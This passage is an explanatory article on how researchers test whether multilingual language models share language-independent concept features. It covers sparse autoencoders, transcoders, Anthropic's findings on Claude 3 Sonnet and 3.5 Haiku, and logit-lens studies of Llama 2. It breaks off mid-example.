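# Language-independent concept features in open multilingual models

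## How researchers look for concepts inside a multilingual model

A multilingual language model is a neural network that reads and writes many languages with a single set of parameters. Its training text is often divided very unevenly among those languages. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) notes that English made up 89.7 percent of the training text for Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, and Chinese 0.13 percent. Yet the models can still complete Chinese sentences. A model may learn each concept once and reuse it in every language, keep a separate store of concepts for each language, or work internally in English. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to look at the numbers inside the network while it processes text. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its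 internal parts.

Anthropic reported in 2024 and 2025 that its Claude models represent many concepts in the same way regardless of language. The 2025 report is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect Claude, but they can inspect open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

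### From a prompt to a prediction

A competent model can complete the same sentence in English, French and Chinese. It continues *The opposite of "small" is "* with "big", *Le contraire de "petit" est "* with "grand", and *"小"的反义词是"* with "大".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 of them in Llama 2). A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smallest Llama 2). "Small", "petit" and "小" have separate rows in the table, so at this stage the three prompts have little in common.

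The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest Llama 2 and 80 in the largest. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position by itself. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it:

$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + \Delta$$

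Here $h_{\text{before}}$ is the vector at one position as it enters the layer, $h_{\text{after}}$ is the vector as it leaves, and $\Delta$ is what the layer computes from that position and the ones before it. The running total is called the residual stream. Earlier layers can influence later ones only through it, so *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls it a bottleneck.

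In the example, the last position holds an opening quotation mark in all three languages. By the final layer, the vector at that position must somehow encode that the word was "small", that the task is to give its opposite, and that the answer should be in French. The output step multiplies this vector by a matrix $U$ to get one score per vocabulary token, $z = Uh$, and converts the scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{z_t}$. Since the vectors have the same length at every layer, researchers can also apply the output step to a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens.

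The language of a decoded token is sometimes ambiguous. "Grand" is a word in both French and English, and the token "an" is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore treated Chinese as their clearest case, because many Chinese words are single tokens that can't be mistaken for English.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

An MLP contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). An obvious approach would be to find the neuron for "small" and check whether it activates in all three languages.

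The plan is hard to carry out because many neurons fire on unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron could mislead researchers studying multilingual models, because its firing on both English and Korean isn't evidence of a concept common to the two.

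This is called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, but the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against confusing the two, since neurons could respond to several things for other reasons. Under superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. The directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few concepts are present at any moment, so they interfere very little. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) adds the assumption that the direction indicates which concept is present and the length along it indicates how strongly. If this is right, researchers should look for directions rather than neurons.

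In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function (a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation). Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. However, the whole computation can still be large when firing is sparse. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models and found that the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

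Cammarata concedes that the 90 percent figure depends on what qualifies as "one thing", for instance whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two. That may be a detail in a general account of neurons, but it is the question in dispute for multilingual models. In any case, the claims about Claude concern learned directions, so an outside test needs a way to find such directions in open models.

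### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, separate from the language model, that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call the list a dictionary and its entries features. The SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder computes a strength for each feature from the activation vector $x$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. On the French prompt, a researcher might hope to find separate features for smallness, opposites and French text. Researchers don't specify these concepts before training. They name each feature afterwards,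 usually by reading the passages on which it is most active.

Training pulls in two directions. In Gemma Scope the SAE minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second counts the active features, each at a price of $\lambda$. A high price gives short descriptions that are easier to read and leave more out. To see how much the omissions matter, Lieberum and colleagues put $\hat{x}$ back into the model in place of $x$ and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The damage was consistently greater for the residual stream than for the outputs of single attention or MLP blocks. They suggest that even a small error there can do harm, because all later layers depend on it.

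The choice of $\sigma$ determines which features count as active. A top-k SAE keeps only the $k$ strongest features at each position. A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold, so the number of active features varies from token to token. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different numbers of features shared by French and Chinese simply because they used different cutoffs.

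The size of the dictionary also affects which features researchers find. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists among the open problems that SAEs miss some features that wider ones capture, and that a broad feature in a small dictionary can split into several finer ones in a larger dictionary. A single feature for smallness could, for example, split into a French one and a Chinese one. The evidence for a shared concept would then look weaker, even though the language model was the same.

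An SAE is trained to reproduce its input vector. A transcoder has the same form but is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it imitates a step of computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain the motivation in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. An SAE feature typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and tracing influence through all of them becomes unmanageable. If researchers hold the attention pattern fixed, the direct influence of one transcoder feature on another is linear, and they can calculate it exactly. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also contributes to the outputs of later MLP blocks. Researchers use both kinds to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced which others on one prompt.

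### The public dictionaries

Training dictionaries for every layer of a large model takes a lot of computing power. Gemma Scope used more than 20 percent as much as training GPT-3. Most tests by outside researchers would hardly be feasible without the dictionaries that a few groups have published. These include the three suites already named and the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

| Suite | Models | Location of the dictionaries | Features per dictionary |
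|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; selected layers of 27B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders for 2B | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders; CLTs for 270M and 1B | About 16,000 to 1 million |
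| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B | Residual stream only | 32,000 to 128,000 |

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides software for drawing attribution graphs, along with transcoders for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and cross-layer transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

The suites differ in the models they cover and the text used to train them. Gemma Scope 2 covers one model family at five sizes with one training method, so it is well suited to testing whether larger models share more between languages. He and colleagues trained Llama Scope on SlimPajama, a mostly English corpus. A dictionary trained on little Chinese text has little chance to learn features specific to Chinese, and what it cannot express ends up in the reconstruction error. The Qwen Team used its own pretraining data.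 *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers that a drawback because others cannot reproduce the training, and offers SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models that anyone could retrain from public data.

### Three hypotheses

Earlier studies conflicted on how models handle different languages, according to the overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). Some found evidence that models translate internally into English, while others found evidence of structures common to all languages. It helps to state in advance what one would expect to find under each account.

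The separate-machinery hypothesis is that the model computes in a different part of its activation space for each language. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes this possibility to argue against it. The English-pivot hypothesis is that the model converts the input into something like English, works on that, and converts the answer back. The shared-concept-space hypothesis is that the middle of the network processes smallness and oppositeness in a form that belongs to no language, and later layers can express the result in any of the model's languages.

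| Hypothesis | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate machinery | Different features for each language | Still different: French and Chinese each have their own feature for "small" | French features lead directly to "grand", Chinese ones to "大" |
| English pivot | Different features, followed by a conversion of "petit" and "小" into "small" | The features of the English prompt, including those specific to English | A conversion of "big" into "grand" or "大", which the English prompt does not need |
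| Shared concept space | Different features that feed into common ones | Common features for smallness and opposites; those specific to English are inactive on the other two prompts | Common features for largeness combine with information about the output language |

The outer columns barely help distinguish the three accounts. All three are consistent with language-specific features at both ends, because any model has to take in and produce different tokens for different languages. Chinese provides a stricter test than French because English and French share an alphabet and some vocabulary, which would produce a little overlap even if the model processed each language separately.

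The more features languages share in the middle layers, the weaker the case that the model has separate machinery for each language. It is harder to tell an English pivot from a shared concept space, since both imply high overlap. The difference depends on whether the shared features are English in any meaningful sense, and intermediate positions are possible. Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 has an abstract concept space that lies closer to English than to other languages. In that case, the logit lens could produce "big" from a French prompt without the model having translated anything.

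Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, put the matter more exactly. If concept and language are independent, one could write the representation of a concept $C$ in language $\ell$ as

$$z_{C^\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$$

with the two parts in perpendicular subspaces. Replacing $z_\ell$ would then turn "grand" into "大", and replacing $z_C$ would turn "grand" into "froid" (cold). If the two are entangled, no such split exists, and changing the language disturbs the concept. A single model may also do several of these things at once. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) cites studies that found shared and language-specific structure side by side in the same models, so the sensible question is often how much of each there is, and at which layers.

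### Active features and used features

Even if the same feature for smallness is active on all three prompts, it may play no part in producing the Chinese answer. Hanna and colleagues point out that not all active features affect what a model does, and Wu and colleagues take seriously the possibility that a shared space is only a "vestigial byproduct" of training. Measures of similarity between activations and the logit lens have the same weakness. They show that information is present at some layer, but not whether later layers use it.

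Researchers test a proposed explanation of a feature by intervening on the model. They can set the feature to zero, or they can steer by adding a multiple of its direction to the residual stream, $h' = h + \alpha d$, where a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. In activation patching, they copy a vector from one run of the model into another. They then check whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is right.

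Hanna and colleagues demonstrated the method on Gemma 2 2B with a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model's top prediction was Austin, at 44 percent. They multiplied the activations of features for Texas by −4 and raised the features for California to ten times their original value. The top prediction became Sacramento, at 30 percent. The Qwen Team used a similar intervention when a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. They suppressed a strongly active feature for Chinese text, and the Chinese disappeared. This single example is good evidence that the feature influences the output language, but it is not evidence about whether the model's concepts are shared across languages.

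To test whether the two languages share a feature, researchers can find the smallness feature on the English prompt and suppress it on the Chinese one. If "大" ("big") becomes much less probable, while suppressing an unrelated feature equally hard has little effect, the Chinese computation depends on something that English also uses. A null result would be harder to interpret, because other features might have the same effect or the dictionary might have missed part of the concept. Very strong interventions are also hard to interpret. Ten times a feature's usual activation may never occur in ordinary text, so a large change in the output shows that the feature can influence the answer, but not how much it normally contributes.

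## What Anthropic reported about Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2024, Anthropic researchers found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that fire on the same subject in several languages. In 2025, they traced how such features combine to produce an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku and measured how many features a text and its translation share. The 2025 study comes much closer to testing the shared-concept-space hypothesis than the 2024 one, which mostly provides examples.

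### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They chose the middle layer because they expected it to contain abstract features. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations. About 65 percent of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

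One of the live features fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. To see whether it depended on English, the researchers ran the model on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after deleting any English in parentheses. In every example, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. The Chinese example is the strongest evidence that the feature doesn't depend on English, because the Chinese name, 金門大橋, translates the meaning of "Golden Gate" without copying its letters or sound.

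Templeton and colleagues fairly call this a "basic check", since it covers one feature, for one famous landmark, and a few sentences. They also write that many of Sonnet's features are multilingual but don't give a count.

Anthropic measured the specificity of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, or how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires. Claude 3 Opus scored about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (the text is irrelevant to the concept) to 3 (a clean match), and the strongest activations scored very well. Anthropic did not quantify sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present, because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of text about a concept. Sensitivity matters more for multilingual models, because a feature could get a perfect specificity score and still miss half of all French references to the bridge.

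Critics also object to the feature's name. They calculated from the published scores that the median passage on which the feature is active has nothing to do with the bridge, so "Golden Gate Bridge" would describe the feature's strongest activations and not its usual behaviour. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that weaker activations are less specific. They suggest that the feature may fire weakly on related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks, or that a weak activation may reflect low confidence. The dictionary may also have separated the concepts imperfectly. They don't consider very weak activations especially meaningful, and they note that the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most.

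This reply is good enough for the Wikipedia sentences, where the feature fired strongly. It is less convincing for any study that counts even the weakest activation, because two texts could then "share" a feature that means little in either.

The same study includes a more careful check across programming languages. The researchers found a feature that fires on a misspelled variable name in Python and also on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It did not fire on the same misspelling in English prose, so it is not a general detector of typing errors. More basic features for Python code carried over to Java to some extent but not to Haskell. The researchers suspected that abstract features are the most likely to span many programming languages, but the feature for bugs was their only concrete example.

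An SAE's limited coverage may also bias the search towards shared features. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. They estimate that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion live features. A feature that fires on a concept in ten languages has more chances to fire than one tied to a single small language, so an SAE would be more likely to learn it.

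Templeton and colleagues also showed that the bridge feature can affect what the model writes. When they held it at ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The experiment didn't test whether the feature has the same effect in every language, or how it contributes to ordinary answers.

### How an attribution graph works

In the Haiku study, Anthropic traced the influence of one feature on another using the method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They first trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP blocks. It had 30 million features across all layers, of which about 235 were active on an average token. They then replaced the MLP blocks with the transcoder and called the result a replacement model.

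The replacement is imperfect. In tests on a smaller model, its top prediction matched the original's only about half the time. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns at the values the original model produced. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the direct influence of one feature on another becomes linear:

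$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the target, and $A_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the arrow between them in the graph. If a feature for French quotation marks has an activation of 3, and its connection to a feature that promotes the French word for "large" has a weight of 0.2, it contributes 0.6 to that feature's input. The total input to a feature is the sum of the strengths of all the arrows that point to it.

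Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20 percent. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles into "supernodes". The diagrams in their papers mostly show these supernodes.

A graph made in this way is a hypothesis about the original model. To test such graphs, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features and compared the effects on other features with the effects the graphs predicted. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention and much worse many layers later. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they describe their published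 cases as successes and a biased sample.

### The antonym circuit

Lindsey and colleagues drew graphs for three prompts that ask for the opposite of "small", one each in English, French and Chinese, and divided the computation into an operation (finding an antonym), an operand (small) and a language.

On the French prompt, the early layers assemble "contraire" from its tokens and activate antonym features that also fire in other languages. The word "petit" activates multilingual features for small size. At the last position, the antonym features activate multilingual features that promote words for "large". Features for an opening quotation mark in French text, along with other cues to the language, activate features that promote "large" specifically in French. Together, the two paths lead the model to predict "grand". The English and Chinese graphs have the same layout, with their own features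 for quotation marks and output words.

None of the three graphs shows how the model turns "small" into "large", which is an important step. The antonym features seem to do this by changing the model's attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. The graphs therefore show only what goes into the reversal and what comes out. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this gap and give it as an example of the method's weakness.

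Of the 27 features in the supernodes labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Pruning keeps the features that most influence the answer, so the prompts activate much the same features but rely on them to different degrees. Pruning exaggerates this difference somewhat, because a feature that falls just below the cutoff on one prompt disappears from that graph. Neither number estimates how much Haiku shares between languages in general, since the researchers had already picked out these 27 features as multilingual.

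The best evidence that the circuit is real comes from three experiments in which Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features and substituted another. The table gives each strength as a multiple of the group's activation on the prompt it came from.

| Swap | Location | Strength of old and new features | New answer to the English prompt | To the French prompt | To the Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
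| Operation: antonym to synonym | Middle layers, last position | −5 and +6 | "little" | "minuscule" | Chinese for "tiny" |
| Operand: small to hot | Early layers, on the word for "small" | −0.5 and +1.5 | "cold" | "froid" | Chinese for "cold" |
| Language | First few layers, last position | −5 and +6 | Chinese for "big" | English "big" | French "grand" |

The synonym features came from an English prompt, *A synonym of "small" is "*, and the heat features also came from English. When the researchers inserted them into the Chinese computation, the model gave a correct Chinese answer. If Haiku had separate machinery for each language, English features should have had no effect there or produced an English word. In the third swap, the researchers instead changed the language and left the question intact.

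The operand swap is the most convincing of the three because it needed only 1.5 times the normal activation. For the synonym swap, the researchers used six times the normal activation, which they call an unnatural strength, though the answer changed at about four times the normal activation in each language. That similarity suggests that the later layers treat these features alike in all three languages, but interventions this strong leave the features' normal contribution uncertain. Another caveat is that Ameisen and colleagues typically tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

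Another limitation is that the inserted features for synonyms and heat all came from English. If Haiku used English as a pivot, converting Chinese into English internally, English features would work on Chinese prompts too. The study doesn't report inserting French synonym features into the English prompt, which would have been a useful complement. The simplified French and Chinese graphs offer some evidence against a strict pivot, because the multilingual features for "large" lead to the French or Chinese output features without passing through the English ones.

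Lindsey and colleagues also looked at prompts about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. In each language, a few features active in all three languages made up only 0.8 to 2.6 percent of the nodes in the graph, but 10 to 58 percent of the paths went through them. The range of path percentages is wide, and these too are simple factual prompts.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a replication of the antonym circuit in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using neurons in place of transcoder features.

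### English as the default output

Haiku's multilingual features don't treat all languages equally. Lindsey and colleagues report two asymmetries in the connections near the output.

The multilingual features that promote "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. The model relies more on intermediate features specific to French to produce "grand".

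The features for quotation marks also work differently in English. Roughly speaking, the model has to switch French on to answer in French, but the English quotation-mark features act mainly by suppressing other features that would push the answer away from English. Their direct effect on the English features for "large" is weak and mixed. Their strongest suppressive connection is to a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French and opposes it in other languages, above all English.

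Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual and that English is its default output. This claim is weaker than the English-pivot hypothesis because it concerns which word the model produces most easily, not which language the intermediate concepts belong to. It resembles the middle position that Wendler and colleagues took on Llama 2.

The evidence for the English default is also weaker than the evidence for the swaps, because it consists of connection strengths in a few graphs and no intervention targeted the default itself. A direct test would suppress the French language features without inserting any others and check whether the model answers in English. The researchers leave open whether English is the default in other models, and whether a model trained on text more evenly divided among languages would have a default at all.

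### Measuring overlap on translated paragraphs

A handful of prompts can't show how common shared features are. Lindsey and colleagues therefore took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each paragraph they recorded every feature that fired anywhere in it, layer by layer. They then compared the sets for each pair of languages with a measure called intersection over union, or Jaccard overlap:

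$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one. Suppose that at some layer an English paragraph activates 200 features and its French translation activates 180, with 95 in common. Then 200 + 180 − 95 = 285 features are active in at least one text, so the overlap is 95/285 ≈ 0.33.

That number is hard to interpret alone because some features fire on almost any text, so the researchers also compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If an unrelated pair with the same numbers of active features shared 40 of them, its overlap would be 40/340 = 0.12. The difference between 0.33 and 0.12 reflects what the paragraph and its translation share beyond being pieces of text.

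Jaccard overlap gives lower numbers than one might expect. In the example, 95 features are nearly half of the English set and slightly more than half of the French one, yet the overlap is only a third. When both texts activate the same number of features, the share $s$ of each set that also appears in the other is

$$s = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

In Haiku, overlap was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. This fits the idea that early layers convert tokens into concepts and late layers convert concepts back into tokens. The vertical axis of Lindsey and colleagues' chart goes up to only about 0.3, which would correspond to 46 percent of each text's features. So even in the middle layers, a large part of the features that fired on a paragraph did not fire on its translation.

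Some of that gap may come from the dictionary, because a paragraph and its translation may activate different fragments of a feature that has split. Ameisen and colleagues found an example within one language when they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the generalisation they can detect as a lower bound.

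The experiment may also err in the other direction. It counts a feature however briefly it fires in a paragraph, and the baseline corrects for incidental matches only on average. Claude's translations may also follow the originals more closely than a human translator's would. Above all, the experiment measures which features are active, not which ones the model uses, and the results of those two measures differed considerably on the antonym prompts.

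### The source of "more than twice"

Anthropic ran the same experiment on a smaller model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku had higher overlap between languages, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. Both models had more overlap between English and French, and the difference between the models was smaller for that pair.

The best-known number from this comparison comes from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper. Anthropic wrote there that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion of its features" across languages as a smaller model does. The paper's text has no such figure. It describes a higher degree of generalisation, and the sizes are shown only in the chart.

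The post doesn't specify the language pair, the layer, or whether the number allows for the baseline, and these choices matter. If overlap at some layer were 0.10 in the smaller model and 0.21 in Haiku, the ratio would be 2.1. Measured as the share of each text's features that also appear in the other, the same overlap would be 18 and 35 percent, a ratio of 1.9. If unrelated paragraphs scored 0.05 and 0.08, subtracting that baseline from the original scores would leave 0.05 and 0.13, a ratio of 2.6. Any of these ratios could be described as a comparison of proportions.

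Anthropic also wrote that shared circuitry increases with scale. The experiment compared active features, not circuits, and it compared only two models. Those models differed in more than size. The smaller one had only been through pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text, while Haiku had also been fine-tuned as an assistant. Their dictionaries differed too, as the details that Ameisen and colleagues give for the largest ones show:

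| | Smaller model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5 percent | 21.7 percent |
| Text used to train the transcoder | Pretraining data | Pretraining and fine-tuning data |

These differences could bias the result in either direction. More active features per token give two texts more opportunities to match. A larger dictionary tends to contain narrower features, which would reduce overlap, and a higher reconstruction error means that more of Haiku's activity is missing from the count. Model size may well have an effect, but this comparison can't separate it from the effects of these differences. Tests on open models of several sizes can isolate it better if the models' dictionaries are alike.

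Outsiders can't rerun the comparison because Anthropic has not released the weights of Sonnet, Haiku or the smaller model, which it describes only as an 18-layer research model. It has not released the dictionaries it trained on Sonnet and Haiku either. Templeton and colleagues say they withheld Sonnet's size and some of the units on their charts for safety and competitive reasons. The amount of French and Chinese text in each model's training data is also unknown, although it could affect the overlap as much as the number of parameters does.

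### Five claims to test on open models

The two studies make five claims that researchers can check on models they are able to inspect.

1. Shared features exist. The same feature fires on the same content in different languages, including languages with different scripts, and does so more often than on unrelated text.
2. Shared features do causal work. Changing one alters the answer appropriately in several languages. The evidence is better if the change is close to natural strength and if features found in languages other than English also work.
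3. Sharing peaks in the middle layers. Features near the input and output are more specific to one language.
4. Sharing grows with scale. A larger model has a greater overlap between translations than a smaller one from the same family, once the dictionaries and the baseline are comparable.
5. English is the default output. Shared features promote English words more directly than others, and the model needs additional language-specific features to answer in French or Chinese.

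## Decoding intermediate layers into words: does Llama 2 work in English?

Wendler and colleagues raised this question a few months before Anthropic's report on Claude 3 Sonnet. They applied the logit lens, which needs no dictionary of features, to Llama 2 and found that when the model translated a French word into Chinese, the most probable next word in its intermediate layers was English. Other groups have since found the same pattern in several models trained mostly on English. They disagree about whether these models use English as a pivot or a shared concept space that lies closer to English than to other languages.

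### From "fleur" to "花"

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, treats the vector at a middle layer as though it had come out of the last one. Let $h^{(j)}$ be the vector at the final position of the prompt after layer $j$, rescaled as the model normally does before its output step. Let $u_t$ be the row of the output matrix $U$ that belongs to token $t$. The probability of $t$ at layer $j$ is then

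$$P_j(t) = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot h^{(j)}}}{\sum_s e^{u_s \cdot h^{(j)}}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Roughly speaking, a token scores well if its output vector points in much the same direction as $h^{(j)}$.

One of Wendler and colleagues' prompts gives four French words with their Chinese translations, such as "neige" and "雪" (snow). It ends with "fleur" and an opening quotation mark where the fifth translation should go. At the last layer of the smallest Llama 2, the most probable token is the correct translation, "花", but in the layers before that it is "flower". The prompt contains no English, so the English word must come from the model's processing.

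To repeat this on many words, Wendler and colleagues searched Llama 2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations. They found 139, mostly nouns. For each, they could read the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent directly from the lens.

They also translated the words into German, French and Russian, and dropped any that began with the same token as the English word. For instance, they dropped "photographier" because it shares "photo" with "photograph". That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Many of these take several tokens, so they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word.

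They used the words in three tasks, which they ran on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the translation task, the model had to translate a word, as in the "fleur" prompt. In the repetition task, it only had to copy a word in the same language. In the cloze task, it had to fill a gap in a sentence, such as one about something people give as a gift and find in gardens.

### English in the middle, Chinese at the end

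All three models behaved alike on translation into Chinese and on the Chinese cloze task. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then declined. The probability of the Chinese word rose slowly, overtook that of the English word, and then rose sharply in the last five layers.

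The early layers' predictions had an entropy of about 14 bits, equivalent to a choice between some 16,000 equally likely tokens, or half the vocabulary, so they did not favour a third language. Entropy fell steeply as the probability of English rose. The lens therefore reveals almost nothing about the first half of the model, including whether the early layers process French and Chinese separately.

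German, French and Russian gave the same sequence, as did Mistral 7B, a model from a different developer. Wendler and colleagues also tested Estonian, which made up very little of Llama 2's training data. In translation into Estonian, the intermediate layers again decoded to English words, but the smallest Llama 2 model failed the Estonian cloze task completely.

The results on the repetition task are harder to explain as internal translation. Copying a word doesn't require English, yet the probability of the English word still rose first for German, French and Russian. For Chinese, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together, or the Chinese rose first. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the model's vocabulary is responsible. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French words, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian.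 If a language has no token for a word, the nearest available token may well be English. Estonian doesn't fit this explanation, because only one of its 99 words was a single token, yet Estonian still overtook English early when the model repeated words.

### Why Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that Llama 2 translates into English

These readings make it tempting to say that Llama 2 works in English. Wendler and colleagues drew a more cautious conclusion after measuring how much of each vector bears on the choice of the next word at all. They called the quantity token energy:

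$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean of } \cos^2(h, u_t) \text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{mean of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t) \text{ over all pairs of tokens } s, t}$$

The cosine is 1 or −1 if two vectors lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. The formula compares how closely $h$ aligns with the output vectors to how closely they align with each other. A vector with low token energy lies mostly in directions that hardly affect the next word, although later layers can still use what it contains.

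On translation into Chinese, the 80 layers of the largest model fell into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the prediction | Token energy | Most probable language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20 percent | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20 percent | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30 percent | Chinese |

In Wendler and colleagues' account, the first phase combines tokens into words and larger units of meaning. In the second, the vector is in a concept space and represents the idea of a flower, along with the context and the language to answer in. The third phase turns the concept into a word in that language and discards information that isn't needed to predict the next token, which is why token energy rises.

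The middle row is the important one because token energy didn't rise when "flower" became the most probable token, though it did when the model settled on a Chinese word. If the model had first completed a translation into English, one would expect a similar rise for "flower". Wendler and colleagues concluded that the model's internal common language is made up of concepts, and that these concepts are biased towards English because English dominated the training text. They would still call English a pivot in a semantic sense, but not in the sense that the model produces English words as an intermediate step.

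The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a small contrast. Token energy reached only 30 percent in the last layers, where the model was producing Chinese words, so 20 percent isn't obviously low. The remaining directions could also contain almost anything, including information specific to English. Low token energy is evidence that the middle layers are not about to output "flower", but it doesn't show that their contents are neutral between languages.

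### How a neutral state can look English

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the lens could mislead. Suppose vectors have only three components: how strongly they express the concept of a flower, their language (positive for English, negative for Chinese), and other information that the output step ignores. Let the output vectors be

$$u_{\text{flower}} = (3, 1, 0), \qquad u_{\text{花}} = (2, -1, 0)$$

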